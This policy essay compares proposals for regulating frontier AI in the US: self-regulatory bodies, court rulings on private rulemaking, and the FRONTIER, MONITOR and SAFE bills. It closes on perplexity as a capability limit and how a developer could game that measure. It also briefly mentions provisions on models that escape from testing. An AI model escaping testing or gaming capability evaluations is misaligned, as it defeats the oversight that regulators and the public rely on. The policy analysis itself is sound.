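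The agency could veto a candidate but not appoint one, apart from any role it had in choosing the first board. A safer rule would let the agency fill any seat that the industry governors had kept empty for a few months.

The charge on computing is meant to stop a developer from threatening to withhold its fees. It only partly works, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models and also sell computing power. The minimum charge that Thomas wants Congress to write into the law is probably better protection.

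Thomas also expects members to want their competitors scrutinised. The auditors' record gives this some support, since peer reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. But a dozen companies that deal with each other constantly may learn to go easy on one another. Nasdaq's dealers competed too, and for years they tolerated a pricing convention that suited them all.

Steele (2026), writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, bases a wider objection on past financial crises. Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but not all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

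The 2008 crisis supports this view. FINRA mostly policed how brokers treated their customers, while many of the worst losses came from mortgage securities held by banks and insurers. An AI SRO could test every member's models carefully and still miss the harm caused when different companies' models interact, or when a hospital uses a good model badly. Google's plan partly addresses this objection by leaving everyday uses of AI to existing laws and agencies.

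### Small developers and open models

Most start-ups would not have to deal with these bodies. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier and give open-source developers representation on the board. Thomas's threshold would also exempt nearly all developers except those that spend an enormous amount on training.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers can't recall them and may be in China, where they would have little reason to obey an American body. Thomas would put the burden on American businesses that offer these models to users. The supervising agency, not the SRO, would write the rules for them. That is sensible, since many of the SRO's members would be competing with open models.

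The agency could keep a register of open models that it had tested at public expense, and businesses could deploy no other open models. They would also have to attest that they hadn't altered a model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. A company with five employees might train a registered model to answer questions about plumbing. Such training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the company may not be able to afford the tests that would reveal it. Renting a closed model from a large developer would be less risky. The register would help small businesses, but some would probably still give up on open models.

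### Could the government do the testing?

Supporters of an SRO argue that the government can't attract enough experts. In 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had an appropriation of $15 million. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year and higher salaries. At Thomas's figure of $1 million per engineer, $15 million would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers. Some experts do accept less to work for the government, but probably not enough to test every frontier model thoroughly.

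Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures, but argues that in practice it gives them to SROs. This is only partly right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, already has industry funding, but a $1 million salary for a civil servant would be much harder to get through Congress.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same problem about an OpenAI plan that would require developers to get an assessment before release. The requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. But the paper also pointed out that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The small number of developers makes government inspection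 more affordable, though it also makes an SRO easier to capture.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

An American SRO must also satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private bodies from making binding law without real government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for everyone in the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a later law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

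Court cases over horse racing have tested how much control the government needs over a private body that writes rules. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve rules that were consistent with the law, even if it thought them unwise, and couldn't rewrite them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this made the private authority the real lawmaker. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

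The next dispute was about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system but objected that the private authority could investigate and charge people, with government review only at the end. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, it had just let a telecommunications agency rely on a private company for financial projections because the agency kept the final decision.

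The FINRA case began when the brokers' regulator tried to use a fast procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah firm that FINRA said had repeatedly violated an order to stop certain practices. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and a brokerage that can't trade could go out of business before winning an appeal. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court didn't strike down FINRA or its other powers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

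These cases suggest that an AI SRO would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if its supervising agency could edit its rules, enforce them directly and review a severe penalty before it took effect. Thomas's design gives the agency the first two powers and lets it hear appeals. Google's paper mentions an ultimate government veto, which might not satisfy a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning.

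Blocking a model could be the hardest case. A developer might argue that losing its main product for six months would ruin it, just as expulsion would have ruined Alpine. The agency would then have to review the SRO's decision quickly, and would need its own experts to do that well. Hiring more of them would weaken the case for leaving the work to an SRO.

The doctrine also conflicts with Thomas's hope that the board will be independent of politics. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so letting the agency rewrite rules also gives the White House power over them. Thomas would restrict those rewrites to certain subjects and require public comment, written reasons and judicial review. These limits would help, but a determined administration could still have a lot of influence.

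A voluntary body would have fewer constitutional problems because it wouldn't make binding law. Thomas suggests starting with one under the Defense Production Act, which could protect companies from antitrust claims while they agreed on tests. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the standards.

### Competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes several private bodies instead of one. The government would license them, and each would write standards and certify developers that met its standards. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Hadfield and Clark's plan for "regulatory markets" is similar but compulsory. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and companies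 would have to buy regulation from a licensed private provider.

One attraction is that a private regulator could try a new method without imposing it on the whole industry. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, told Capitol Releases that freezing a perfect set of rules in place wouldn't work, and called for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But there may be no outcomes to judge verifiers by until a catastrophe happens. Before then, developers could easily prefer whichever regulator asked the least of them, as banks did when they shopped for credit ratings.

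Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless regulator's licence, and the developers it had certified would then lose their legal protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator. It's a good idea, though if three of the largest developers had chosen the same regulator, the government might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

### The federal bills

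Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other members from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It would rely on independent verification organisations, private evaluators that would check AI developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license and oversee these organisations. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

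A competing draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft also required outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

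Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of releasing the model.

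Export controls had just shut down two of Anthropic's models, so the company had reason to want a judge involved. An emergency order that lasts a few weeks, with a court hearing before any extension, would protect a company from arbitrary treatment without making the government wait. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape from testing. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

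Many campaigners wanted something much stricter. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter to Senate leaders from groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, and to require independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they couldn't be trusted to write their own safety rules. The letter didn't explain how the government would find the experts to write the standards.

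Senator Adam Schiff made a similar complaint that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He blamed Congress for letting social media companies regulate themselves and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act with a revised FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and has no binding federal safety standards.

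| Bill | Who tests models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | By winning a court order | Overrides those on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Through the new regulator | Keeps them |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | By refusing a licence | Keeps them |
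| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Keeps them |

The SAFE AI Act would take more control over standards away from developers than the other proposals. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government would set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

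Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but worry that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. But the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, so the delay is less dangerous than it sounds, and CAISI would need much of that time to hire people. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Moving them between companies and requiring a waiting period before a developer could hire them would help.

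### Limiting AI by perplexity

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. To do that, CAISI would need a way to measure capability, and developers could gain a lot by influencing which measure it chooses.

Hashim and colleagues report that at the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Such standards could, for example, use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

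To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice models work with pieces of words.) For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a perplexity below which a model would need extra safeguards.

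The measure has some advantages. It gives a single number, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer, and tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped establish the last point in research published in 2020.

Perplexity measures only part of what a model can do, though. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks and can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could also make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its dangerous skills intact.

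These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. A regulator could combine it with tests of hacking and other dangerous skills, and with a limit on the computing power used in training. Outsiders usually can't calculate the perplexity of a closed model, because its developer doesn't release all the probabilities needed. CAISI would therefore have to get access to the models or base its limits on numbers supplied by the companies being regulated.
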